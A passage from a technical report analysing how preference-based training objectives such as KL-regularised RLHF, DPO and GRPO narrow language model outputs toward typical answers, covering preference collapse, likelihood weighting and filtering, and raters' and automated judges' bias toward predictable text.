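Both metaphors can become more common if training removes worse answers. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove that rewarding every correct answer raises each one's probability in proportion to its starting probability. They call this reinforcement bias and describe it as sharpening. But if two correct answers start at 30% and 3%, and training removes all the wrong answers, they end at about 91% and 9%, still a ratio of 10 to 1. The policy has become less varied only because it no longer produces wrong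 answers. The title of the paper by GX-Chen and colleagues is therefore too strong for equally rewarded answers, because the objective preserves the reference model's concentration among them without adding to it.

Unequal rewards have a much larger effect. With β at 0.1, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the same lead multiplies it by more than $10^{43}$. If several good answers differ slightly in score, perhaps only because the reward model is imprecise, the best policy will give essentially all its probability to one of them. Replacing the KL penalty with a plain entropy bonus leaves this exponential dependence on reward unchanged. Only $r/\beta$ matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the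 rewards.

A rare response can become more likely than a common one if its reward is high enough. The two are equally likely when the reward gap equals β times the gap in their reference log-probabilities. In a simulation with two good answers, the common one had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, and the rarer one had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of about −5.95. With these values, the two answers should be equally likely at β ≈ 0.132. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the common answer at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10.

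For the pickpocket to draw level with the river, it needs a reward lead of about 0.44 when β is 0.1, but only 0.044 when β is 0.01. A strong KL penalty therefore keeps answers conventional even when raters like something else better. A weak penalty lets the reward decide, and the policy concentrates on whatever scores highest, conventional or not. (If raters favour predictable text, the reward itself contains a further copy of the prior.)

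### When raters disagree

Rewards come from people's choices, so the same formula predicts how a trained model will answer when people's preferences differ. Xiao and colleagues use the example of the prompt "Please suggest a drink" with the answers coffee and tea. When β is 1, the trained model's probability for each answer is proportional to the reference model's probability times the share of people who prefer that answer.

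Suppose 70% of people prefer coffee, but the reference model recommends tea 95% of the time. Multiplying the reference model's probability for each drink by the share of people who prefer it gives 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035 for coffee and 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285 for tea. After rescaling, the trained model recommends coffee 11% of the time. If the reference model recommends tea 99.9% of the time, coffee ends up at 0.2%. As the reference model approaches certainty, people's preferences stop affecting the result, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. They show that it also occurs under a broad family of alternatives to the KL divergence.

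Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B to see how often reference models are that lopsided. One response usually had nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward models' preferences were spread much more evenly. The researchers are unsure why, but suspect differences in length. If so, the measurement is weak evidence that minority views disappear, because how much the prior favors a view depends on the total probability of all the responses that express it. A long answer recommending coffee may be a million times less likely than a short one recommending tea, even though the model recommends coffee just as often overall, in thousands of different wordings.

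Calling the outcome a bias also assumes that a model should give each answer as often as people prefer it. This assumption is reasonable for matters of taste, and Xiao and colleagues limit their claim to prompts without a single correct answer.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, look at smaller values of β. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $y$ to $y'$, a well-fitted Bradley-Terry reward model gives $y$ a lead of $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting this lead into the optimum gives

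$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

According to Slocum and colleagues, β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1 in RLHF and DPO, so training raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer $y$ to the alternative and the reference model gives both responses equal probability, a β of 0.1 turns odds of 4 to 1 into about a million to one, and the optimal policy produces $y$ 99.9999% of the time.

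When preferences are nearly even, the result depends more on β. A 51% to 49% split becomes 60% to 40% when β is 0.1, and 98% to 2% when β is 0.01. Slocum and colleagues suggest that a trained model would use one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if people hardly care which. This is true at the low end of their range for β but not at the high end. If preferences are exactly tied, training doesn't change the reference model's ratio.

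Exaggerating the majority preference somewhat can help. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the HH-RLHF dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. Amplifying the majority preference then cancels out individual mistakes, as a vote would.

Xiao and colleagues emphasise the reference model's bias, which dominates when β is large, while Slocum and colleagues emphasise another factor in the same formula, the majority's preference, which dominates when β is small. The table shows how often the best policy uses the river metaphor when the only alternative is the pickpocket and the reference model favours the river by 80 to 1.

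| Raters' preference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| 60% prefer the pickpocket | 98.2% | 58.1% | About 0% |
| 60% prefer the river | 99.2% | 99.98% | About 100% |

Only one cell has a real mixture of the two metaphors, and that mixture depends on β being close to the crossover value of 0.09. When β falls to 0.01, the pickpocket metaphor replaces the river metaphor rather than appearing alongside it. Narrowing and conventionality are therefore separate outcomes, and a small β produces conventional answers only if those answers receive a higher reward.

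### The probability multiplier

All of this concerns the best policy, without regard to how training gets there. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the route instead. Their model gives each possible outcome $i$ an adjustable score $z_i$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. There is no KL penalty. Raising $z_i$ slightly increases $p_i$ at a rate of $p_i(1 - p_i)$ and takes probability from every other outcome $k$ at a rate of $p_i p_k$. Adding up the effects on the average reward $\bar{r}$ shows how fast each score moves when training follows the gradient:

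$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar{r}).$$

The term in brackets is the advantage, which is how much better an outcome scores than the policy's current average. The probability multiplier $p_i$ appears in front because the policy is trained on its own samples, so an outcome sampled ten times as often gets ten times as much weight in the update. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the same product of learning rate, probability and advantage for individual tokens. DPO on a fixed dataset has no such multiplier, because the dataset determines how often each pair appears.

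For two outcomes, the gap in log-probability changes at a rate of

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $a$ is the advantage. Suppose a policy gives river metaphors half the time, pickpocket metaphors 10% of the time and incoherent answers 40% of the time. Both metaphors earn a reward of 1 and incoherent answers earn nothing. The average reward is 0.6, so both metaphors have an advantage of 0.4. But the river's score rises at a rate of 0.20 and the pickpocket's at 0.04. Solving the equations for this example, the ratio between them grows from 5 to 1 at the start to about 11 to 1 when incoherent answers have fallen to 10%, and to about 33 to 1 when they have fallen to 1%. Under the closed-form optimum it would have stayed at 5 to 1.

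Sinha and colleagues also tried a grid in which 35 paths lead to one outcome and 7 to another with the same reward. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm for training with verifiable rewards that samples several responses to each prompt and computes their advantages from the group's average reward. The policy reached both outcomes early in training, but nearly all its samples ended up at the one with more paths, despite an entropy bonus. Training may similarly favor ideas that a model can phrase in many ways.

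Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, reach a similar result for GRPO without a KL penalty. They prove that a policy that always gives the same correct answer and one that spreads its probability over all correct answers both get the maximum score, so which one training produces depends on the update rule. In a toy problem with three correct outputs, nearly all the probability went to the one that was most likely at the start. When the outputs started with equal probabilities, chance differences in the samples determined which one came to dominate, so a model can narrow without becoming more conventional.

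GRPO makes the effect last longer because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of sixteen responses in a group is wrong, this division raises a correct response's advantage from 0.06 to 0.26. The common answer's lead therefore keeps growing at a fair rate even when few mistakes remain.

Small samples put rare answers at a further disadvantage. A correct answer with a probability of 1% has only a 15% chance of appearing among sixteen samples, while one with a probability of 30% is almost certain to appear. Gai and colleagues call this selection bias. In their analysis, a KL penalty doesn't remove it, because a correct answer that wasn't sampled gets the same estimated reward as a wrong one. With β at 0.1, an answer that misses a reward of 1 ends up about 22,000 times less likely, relative to the others, than if it had received the reward. Their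 model draws one set of samples from the original policy. Real training draws samples repeatedly, which gives a rare answer more chances to appear, although each chance gets smaller as the answer's probability falls.

### Whether collapse is inevitable

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable under expected-return training, regardless of exploration, regularisation or the optimisation algorithm, and that it doesn't require unequal rewards. The last claim contradicts their own equation if it means that all outcomes have the same reward, because every advantage is then zero, and so is the expected update, however uneven the probabilities are. A more probable answer gains on an equally rewarded but less probable one only while the policy still gives some worse answers.

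As those answers disappear, the drift slows. In the exact equations it never stops, and the ratio eventually exceeds any limit, but each doubling takes about four times as long as the one before. The prediction of complete collapse therefore holds in this idealised case, but only after unlimited training. In a run of ordinary length, the amount of narrowing depends on how many bad answers the policy gave at the start and on when training stops.

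The algorithm also matters. Natural policy gradient measures each step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, which removes the multiplier, so the probabilities of equally rewarded outcomes keep their ratio. Sinha and colleagues write in their abstract that log-ratios change in proportion to the reward difference, which is true of natural policy gradient but not of their own theorem. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that a continuous version of natural policy gradient converges to the optimal policy closest to the initial one. For a single prompt, that is the initial policy with the lower-reward answers removed and the rest scaled up.

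*RL's Razor* (2025) makes a similar claim for policy gradient methods when rewards are 0 or 1. Its apparent conflict with the multiplier comes from how each paper idealises an update. *RL's Razor* models training as reweighting the policy towards correct responses and then refitting it to the result, which preserves the ratios if the policy can represent any distribution. Sinha and colleagues model it as many small steps in the scores, and those steps favour common outcomes. GRPO takes small gradient steps, so their model seems closer to practice on this point.

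A KL penalty changes the outcome more fundamentally, because it replaces each reward $r_i$ with $r_i - \beta \log \frac{p_i}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)}$. If the ratio of the river's probability to the pickpocket's rises above its value in the reference model, the river's penalty increases and its advantage falls below the pickpocket's. The scores stop moving only when the penalised rewards are all equal, and rearranging that condition gives the closed-form optimum again. The multiplier affects how fast the scores reach this optimum and the path they take, but not the optimum itself.

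*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this optimum is unique and gives every response nonzero probability, as long as the reference model does, and concludes that the KL penalty rules out collapse. That conclusion is too strong, because a response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ meets this condition but would almost never be sampled. Later in the paper, Sinha and colleagues more accurately describe KL penalties as opposing and softening the collapse.

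In both accounts, answers that were more probable at the start keep their advantage, and an equally rewarded rare answer does not catch up on average. In the closed form, the ratio between the two stays fixed at any β above zero, while under the multiplier it widens as long as worse answers remain. The closed form better describes runs with a substantial penalty and enough updates, where the policy should return to the prior ratio. When β is at or near zero, the pull back toward that ratio is absent or too slow to matter, so the multiplier is the better description. Researchers could check this by recording the ratio of two equally rewarded answers at several points during training.

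### Early stopping and shared parameters

The closed form describes where training would end if nothing limited it. Xiao and colleagues explicitly assume that the policy can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the exact optimum. Real training satisfies neither assumption. Korbak and colleagues note that a language model may be unable to represent the posterior. Developers also stop long before the optimum, often because the reward model becomes unreliable. The figure of 99.9999% for an 80% majority is therefore a limit, and a real run may stop well short of it.

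Early stopping doesn't restore people's preferences either. Xiao and colleagues argue that it can reduce the bias but not remove it, since the target is biased. Even the reduction seems doubtful when the bias comes from the reference model. A policy whose training stops early has moved less from that model, so in the drinks example it would still recommend tea about as often as the reference model did. Early stopping helps more against the exaggeration of majorities, which builds up as the policy approaches the optimum.

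These equations depart from practice more seriously in treating each response to each prompt separately. In a language model, the same parameters produce every response, so an update that makes one river metaphor more likely probably makes similar ones more likely too. It may also encourage familiar phrasing in answers to unrelated prompts, so training could narrow answers that no rater compared. A preference for originality on some prompts might spread in the same way, and the equations don't determine which effect would be stronger.

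## What a likelihood weight or filter adds

Without an explicit weight, the best policy produces two equally rewarded answers in the same ratio as the reference model. A likelihood weight or filter changes that ratio only if it treats a label differently depending on which response won.

Take two responses $a$ and $b$ to one prompt, and suppose that a share $p$ of raters prefers $a$. Let $w_{ab}$ be the weight on a label that $a$ won, and $w_{ba}$ the weight on a label that $b$ won. The average DPO loss on this pair is

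$$-p\, w_{ab} \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\, w_{ba} \log \sigma(-m),$$

where $m$ is the DPO margin of $a$ over $b$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$m = \log \frac{p}{1-p} + \log \frac{w_{ab}}{w_{ba}}.$$

The first term is the reward gap that the Bradley-Terry model would infer from unweighted labels, and the second is what the weighting adds. This formula is original to this report, as are the worked numbers below unless a paper is cited for them. A published theorem covers one important case.

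### Weights that ignore which response won

WPO multiplies each pair's loss by the probabilities of both responses, so the weight is the same whichever one won. This makes the second term zero, so the ideal margin is the same as in DPO. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) proves the corresponding result for its own preference loss, which has no reference model. It shows that any positive symmetric weight leaves the solution unchanged, even if the weight depends on the current policy, as long as no gradient passes through the weight. The theorem assumes unlimited data that fits the Bradley-Terry model and covers every possible pair. It also assumes a tabular model, which can set the probability of each response separately.

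The weights matter in real training, where data and the number of updates are limited. Suppose a model tells three jokes about coffee with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and a dataset compares each pair equally often. Weighting each comparison by the product of its two jokes' probabilities gives 0.175 for the first and second jokes, 0.035 for the first and third, and 0.0125 for the second and third. The two comparisons that involve the rarest joke then have 21% of the total weight, down from 67% without weighting.

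If raters give the rarest joke a reward lead of 1 over the other two, the ideal policy at β = 1 raises its probability from 5% to about 12.5%, with or without the weights. But for the same total weight, the first weighted updates push the joke up only about a third as hard as unweighted ones, so a short run would leave it closer to 5%. In small samples, chance errors can also make the comparisons inconsistent with each other, and the weighted fit then mostly follows the comparison between the two common jokes.

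Length normalization greatly reduces this effect. If each joke is 20 tokens long, the per-token weights for the three comparisons are about 0.92, 0.85 and 0.80. The largest weight is then only 1.14 times the smallest, compared with 14 times before normalization. WPO as Zhou and colleagues implemented it therefore probably reduces training on rare responses only slightly.

*Soft Preference Optimization* also includes a weight that favours likely pairs. The weight is the sum of the two responses' probabilities raised to the power 0.01, which for a 100-token response softens the differences about as much as averaging per token. With Llama 2 7B, it raised the length-controlled win rate against the fine-tuned starting model from 53.2% to 56.3%, but it gave no improvement in a test on ranked stories. The ideal solution is the same with or without the weight, so any gain must come from how training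 behaves before reaching that solution, or from departures from the theorem's assumptions.

### Limited capacity and divided raters

Two of those assumptions fail in ways that more data cannot fix. One is that the model can set every response's probability separately. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO finds the rewards closest to the true ones among those the model can express, weighting each pair of responses by how often the dataset compares it. A likelihood weight multiplies those frequencies, so it can change which rewards DPO finds.

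Their example has three equally likely responses and a model with one adjustable number. Increasing the number makes the first response more likely and the second less likely, relative to the third. Raters like the second response best and the third least. If most comparisons are between the first and the third, DPO increases the number to fit them, and the best response becomes less likely.

A likelihood weight can cause the same reversal even when all three comparisons are equally frequent. Suppose the best response starts at 5% probability and the other two at 47.5% each. Without weights, training raises the best response's probability, but weighting by the raw probabilities makes training lower it. Per-token weights on 20-token responses are too mild to cause this reversal. A language model is far more flexible than this one-parameter model, but it still has many more possible responses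 than parameters.

The theorem also requires that a single set of rewards can explain everyone's choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that when groups of raters want different things, DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, which is how often a response beats an alternative drawn from the dataset. In one example with two groups and three responses, raising one response's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses how DPO ranks the other two. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves a similar dependence on the mix of alternatives for Bradley-Terry reward models.

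Borda counts can favour bland compromises. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Short and long summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO favours medium ones, which beat each alternative about 50.3% of the time. A likelihood weight would compare every response mainly with the common ones. This could help or hurt an unusual response, depending on how often it beats them, so symmetric weights have no consistent bias towards typical text in this example.

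### Weights that depend on the winner

A filter that discards improbable winners does have a consistent bias. Suppose a developer keeps every label won by the more likely response, but keeps a label won by the less likely one only with probability $k$. The ratio of weights is then $1/k$, so the more likely response gains a reward bonus of

$$\log \frac{1}{k}.$$

The optimal policy depends on rewards divided by β, so this bonus multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by $(1/k)^{1/\beta}$. Consider two equally good responses with reference probabilities of 60% and 40%. With $k = 0.5$, the second response loses half the labels it won, so the first wins twice as many of the remaining labels. At β = 1, the best policy gives the two responses 75% and 25%. At β = 0.1, the original ratio of 1.5 grows by a factor of $2^{10}$, and the first response becomes about 1,500 times as likely as the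 second.

With the three jokes, the bonus is 0.69 for each pair, however far apart their likelihoods are. No single set of rewards fits this exactly, because if each joke leads the next by 0.69, the first should lead the third by 1.39, not 0.69. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives each joke a lead of about 0.47 over the next. If raters think all three are equally good, the ideal probabilities are about 80%, 18% and 2% at β = 1, and the first joke has 99.7% at β = 0.1. A symmetric weight would leave them at 70%, 25% and 5% for either β.

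Reversing labels has a larger effect than dropping them, especially when raters prefer the unusual response. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the less likely response. If a filter drops half of the labels favoring that response, it still wins 67% of the remaining comparisons. If a method reverses those labels instead, the response wins only 40%.

A weight can also vary smoothly with likelihood. Suppose each label's weight is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{chosen})^{\lambda}$, where λ sets the strength. The extra term in the margin is then $\lambda \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}$, which is the same as adding $\lambda \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to the reward. Unlike the bonus from the filter, it fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly for any number of responses. The optimum becomes

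$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1 + \lambda/\beta} \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Weighting by the rejected response's probability has the opposite effect. A label counts most when it penalises a likely response. This weighting amounts to subtracting $\lambda \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ from the reward. The table gives the results for the 60/40 example, with β and λ both 0.1.

| Weight on each label | Addition to the reward | First response's probability |
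|---|---|---|
| None, or any symmetric weight | None | 60% |
| Chosen response's probability to the power λ | $+\lambda \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | 69% |
| Rejected response's probability to the power λ | $-\lambda \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | 50% |
| Filter with $k = 0.5$ | $\log 2$ for the likelier response | 99.9% |

WPO's symmetric weight is the product of the weights in the two middle rows, whose effects cancel. The factor for the rejected response, which gave WPO most of its gain, is also the one that should counteract narrowing. The calculation assumes many labels per pair, but preference datasets usually have only one, so in practice the effect would have to come from patterns across similar pairs.

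WPO's weights also create feedback because they come from the current policy. With the chosen half alone, a response that becomes more likely gets more weight, which makes it more likely still. For equally good responses, the exponent on the prior is $\beta/(\beta - \lambda)$ instead of $1 + \lambda/\beta$, which grows without limit as λ approaches β. Beyond that point, no mixture of responses is stable. With the rejected half, the exponent is $\beta/(\beta + \lambda)$, which is between 0 and 1, so the policy becomes more even without ever favouring the rarer response.

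### Raters as the source of the weight

If raters prefer predictable text, the labels already contain a one-sided bias before a developer adds any weight. Zhang and colleagues model this typicality bias by splitting the reward into the response's true usefulness and a bonus for likelihood:

$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y).$$

They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two responses. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

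$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma} \exp\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

This is the same formula as for a weight on the chosen response, with α in place of λ. If a developer adds such a weight to labels from biased raters, the two effects add, and the exponent becomes $1 + (\alpha + \lambda)/\beta$.

Among equally useful responses, any positive α makes the policy more concentrated than the reference model. Zhang and colleagues call the bias a tiebreaker because it decides between otherwise equal responses. As γ grows, nearly all the probability goes to the most likely response.

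The bias also makes it harder for a better but unusual answer to win. In the earlier example, the reference model was 80 times as likely to compare time to a river as to a pickpocket. For the two comparisons to become equally likely, the pickpocket's true usefulness must be higher by $(\alpha + \beta) \log 80$. Without typicality bias, this threshold falls towards zero as β does. With α at 0.1, it never falls below 0.44, so weakening the KL penalty cannot fully remove the advantage of the more typical answer.

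### Whole-response and per-token likelihood

The size of this effect depends heavily on how likelihood enters the reward. Zhang and colleagues write their formula with the log-likelihood of the whole response, but they estimate α from per-token averages. For responses of $T$ tokens, a per-token bonus gives an exponent of

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta T}.$$

Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. The whole-response formula gives an exponent of γ = 6, which turns a 60/40 split between equally good responses into 92/8. If the responses are 100 tokens long and the bonus applies per token, the exponent is only 1.05, and the split stays close to 60/40. Both exponents narrow the outputs, but using a per-token estimate in the whole-response formula exaggerates the narrowing.

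A small exponent can still matter because long responses often differ greatly in likelihood. If one 100-token response has a typical token probability of 0.6 and another has 0.5, a per-token bonus that multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.5 at β = 0.1 would multiply it by about 9,000 at β = 0.01. The narrowing could therefore be large for developers who use a weak KL penalty.

The two measures also favour different kinds of text. A reward based on whole-response likelihood favours short answers. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested this by training Qwen2.5 3B to maximise likelihood on maths problems. Final accuracy was 19.6% when the model could shorten its answers, but 60.0% when the likelihood calculation covered a fixed number of tokens.

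Averaging per token removes the reward for stopping early but creates one for padding. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the next repetition is usually easy for a model to predict, so repeating it raises the average. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that probability rewards led to very brief answers and averaged confidence rewards led to repetition. A likelihood filter could therefore change the length and format of a model's answers as well as their ideas, and researchers measuring narrowing would need to separate these effects.

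### Likelihood as the only reward

Research on "sharpening" studies the same mathematics without any preferences from raters. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use a model's own log-likelihood as its reward, which they call self-reward. With a KL penalty towards the same model, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

This is the formula of Zhang and colleagues with α = 1 and equal true usefulness for every response. At β = 1, it squares each probability and rescales, so the three jokes go from 70%, 25% and 5% to about 88%, 11% and 0.4%. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) defines the general form, the power distribution, as a model's distribution raised to an exponent above 1. Mittal and colleagues point out that lowering the sampling temperature only approximates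 this, because temperature adjusts one token at a time, while the power distribution depends on the probability of the whole response.

Huang and colleagues also analyse a version that filters responses. The model writes several answers to each prompt, keeps the one it assigns the highest likelihood, and trains on the answers it kept. GRAPE is similar but chooses among responses that mostly come from other models. Filtering can narrow a model very quickly. Suppose a model tells two jokes with probabilities of 51% and 49%. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities gives 52% and 48%. If the model instead writes eight samples and keeps the likeliest, it keeps the first joke 99.7% of the time, because that joke only has to appear once among the eight.

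The analysis by Huang and colleagues explains this difference. Their guarantee for the reinforcement learning version requires the most likely response to lead the others by a clear margin, since a small difference in likelihood makes only a small difference in reward. The filter needs no margin because it uses only the order of the likelihoods. But it needs enough samples for the most likely response to appear, and that number grows as the response's probability falls. For long, open-ended answers, where any exact wording is extremely improbable, a few samples will rarely include the most likely response. The filter would still favour the more predictable of the samples it has.

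Huang and colleagues chose this objective because a model's likeliest answers are often its best. When Phi-3.5-Mini answered maths problems, its correct solutions had noticeably higher likelihoods than its incorrect ones. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) expresses the condition as a gap $\delta$, the average log-likelihood of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones. If $P$ is the model's accuracy under the power distribution, raising the exponent changes accuracy at a rate of

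$$P(1 - P)\,\delta.$$

Sharpening therefore improves accuracy while $\delta$ is positive and reduces it when $\delta$ is negative. The gap depends on the exponent, so its sign can change as sharpening proceeds.

He et al. prove a related result for training that rewards whichever final answer is most common among a model's samples. If the same answer stays in the lead and each update increases its share, the policy ends up giving only that answer, whether or not it is right. Solutions that lead to that answer keep their initial probabilities relative to one another, so in theory the model can still reach it through varied reasoning.

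The benefit is also less reliable than the theory might suggest. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained models to match the power distribution directly and found noisy gains that appeared only for certain models and sampling tasks. Jokes and metaphors also have no correct answer for likelihood to indicate, so sharpening would improve their quality only if people liked the model's most probable ones best.

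Repeated rounds make the narrowing worse. Suppose each trained policy becomes the next round's reference model, and every round applies an exponent of 1.5 to the probabilities of equally good responses. After five rounds, the combined exponent is about 7.6, and a 60/40 split has become 96/4. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulations of repeated training on generated data, using simple statistical distributions instead of language models. When each generation's data replaced the last and a filter selected samples using a local reference, the smallest group in a mixed population disappeared at sample sizes of 100 and 300. The group shrank but survived when new data was added to the old.

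### When the discarded labels are errors

A one-sided filter can also make labels more accurate. Suppose 90% of raters would prefer the more typical of two responses, but random mistakes reverse 20% of the labels. The typical response then wins only 74% of the labels. Dropping half the labels won by the unusual response raises this to 85%, which is closer to the true 90%.

Now suppose 90% of raters would prefer the unusual response, with the same rate of mistakes. The random mistakes lower its support in the dataset to 74%, and the same filter lowers it further, to 59%. People then appear nearly indifferent in the remaining labels.

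A filter is more useful the more often the typical response is the better one. This may be common for factual questions, since a well-trained model usually gives true statements more probability than false ones, but there is less reason to expect it for creative requests. A developer could check by collecting careful judgements on a small sample of each kind of prompt, then filtering only the kinds where most preferences for the unusual response turn out to be mistakes.

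## Do raters and automated judges already favour typical text?

A one-sided filter strengthens any preference for typical text that the labels already have. Suppose the more typical of two responses wins 58% of comparisons, about the average that Zhang and colleagues found across several public datasets. Dropping half of the labels that the other response won raises this to 73%. Whether the increase does harm depends on why the labels favoured typical responses in the first place. Raters may like familiar wording for its own sake, or predictable responses may be better on average.

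### Typicality in the HelpSteer ratings

Zhang and colleagues looked for the lean in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate scores for each response's correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that had the same prompt and the same correctness score, and computed each response's average log-likelihood per token, $\bar{\ell}$, under two base models. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model of which response had the higher helpfulness score:

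$$P(y_1 \text{ more helpful}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[\bar{\ell}(y_1) - \bar{\ell}(y_2)]\big).$$

A positive α means the more predictable response tends to win. The estimates were 0.57 ± 0.07 and 0.65 ± 0.07, both far from zero. A second fit used all 28,283 pairs and added the difference in correctness as a predictor.

| Base model | Pairs | α | Odds ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
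| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 | 1.42 |
| GLM 4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 | 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All | 0.46 | 1.80 |
| GLM 4.5 | All | 0.49 | 1.83 |

The preference for typical text is clear but fairly mild. If two responses have typical token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, an α of 0.57 gives the more predictable one a 52.6% chance of the higher score. A gap of one standard deviation, about three times as large, raises that chance to 59%. In the full set, α is lower but the odds ratio per standard deviation is higher, because the likelihood gaps are about twice as spread out. Perhaps the full set has more responses that are both wrong and oddly written.

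### What else α could be measuring

Matching responses on correctness doesn't control for clarity, style, length or completeness. If these qualities raise the reward by δ for each unit of log-likelihood, the fit returns roughly α + δ and can't separate the two. Length could easily have this effect. Later tokens tend to be easier to predict because the model has more context, so longer responses often have a higher average log-likelihood per token. If raters like fuller answers, the estimate will be positive even if they don't care about typicality.

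Fluency is harder to deal with because it is part of what raters are supposed to reward. A garbled sentence is improbable and also worse than a clear one, so raters could favour probable text because they dislike clumsy writing or because they like the familiar. If they like the familiar, they should rate a neat metaphor comparing time to a pickpocket below an equally well-written one comparing it to a river. If they only dislike clumsy writing, they should rate the two the same. The HelpSteer estimates pool all kinds of prompts, so they can't show which explanation holds for creative requests, where Zhang and colleagues expect the bias to matter most.

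The fit also predicts which response scored higher, so it presumably leaves out pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Typicality didn't break the tie in those pairs, so leaving them out makes the estimate exaggerate how often typicality decides between two responses.

Because the fit averages likelihood per token, its α would greatly exaggerate the narrowing if put straight into the γ formula for whole responses.

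### The same check on other datasets

Zhang and colleagues repeated a simpler version of the test on four more datasets, with five smaller base models. For 2,500 pairs from each dataset, they counted how often the preferred response was the more likely one. This happened in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. They describe this as 4 to 12 points above chance, but the lowest rate is 1.6 points above chance, which is within sampling error.

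This version did not control for correctness, so the rates may only show that base models find good answers more probable than bad ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues interpreted the same percentages roughly that way, as agreement between base models and human preferences before any preference training. Both interpretations fit the numbers. GPT-4 labelled one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, so that dataset is evidence about an automated judge rather than about people.

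The bias toward typical text also doesn't appear everywhere. Kong and colleagues computed average perplexity differences and found that its direction depended on the dataset. A few extreme pairs can move an average, so the average can disagree with a count, but a strong and universal bias should have shown up in both.

### Automated judges and predictable text

Automated judges matter here because developers use them to label training data as well as to evaluate finished models. Researchers studying their biases first looked at whether judges favour their own answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) called this "self-enhancement bias", a term borrowed from social psychology, but had too little data to tell whether the bias existed. Later studies examined directly whether judges favour predictable text.

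Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate news summaries that experts had already rated, and computed the summaries' perplexities with another OpenAI model. Summaries that GPT-4 scored 2 out of 5 for coherence had a mean perplexity of 8.15, and those it scored 5 had a mean of 5.34. For summaries that the experts gave the same scores, the means were 6.80 and 6.36, a much smaller difference in the same direction.

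GPT-4 even tended to score summaries higher when the original article was more predictable. The mean perplexity of the articles was 8.32 for summaries given its lowest coherence score and 6.51 for those given its highest, while the experts' scores showed almost no such difference. This is good evidence of bias, since a predictable article doesn't make its summary better. However, comparing the average perplexity at each score can exaggerate the difference between GPT-4 and the experts. GPT-4 marked more harshly than the experts on at least one criterion, and if it gives top marks to fewer summaries, those summaries will be a more extreme group.

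Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by putting the human and judge scores on the same scale, subtracting the human score from the judge's, and correlating the difference with the text's log-likelihood. A correlation of zero would mean that the judge's errors are unrelated to how predictable the text is.

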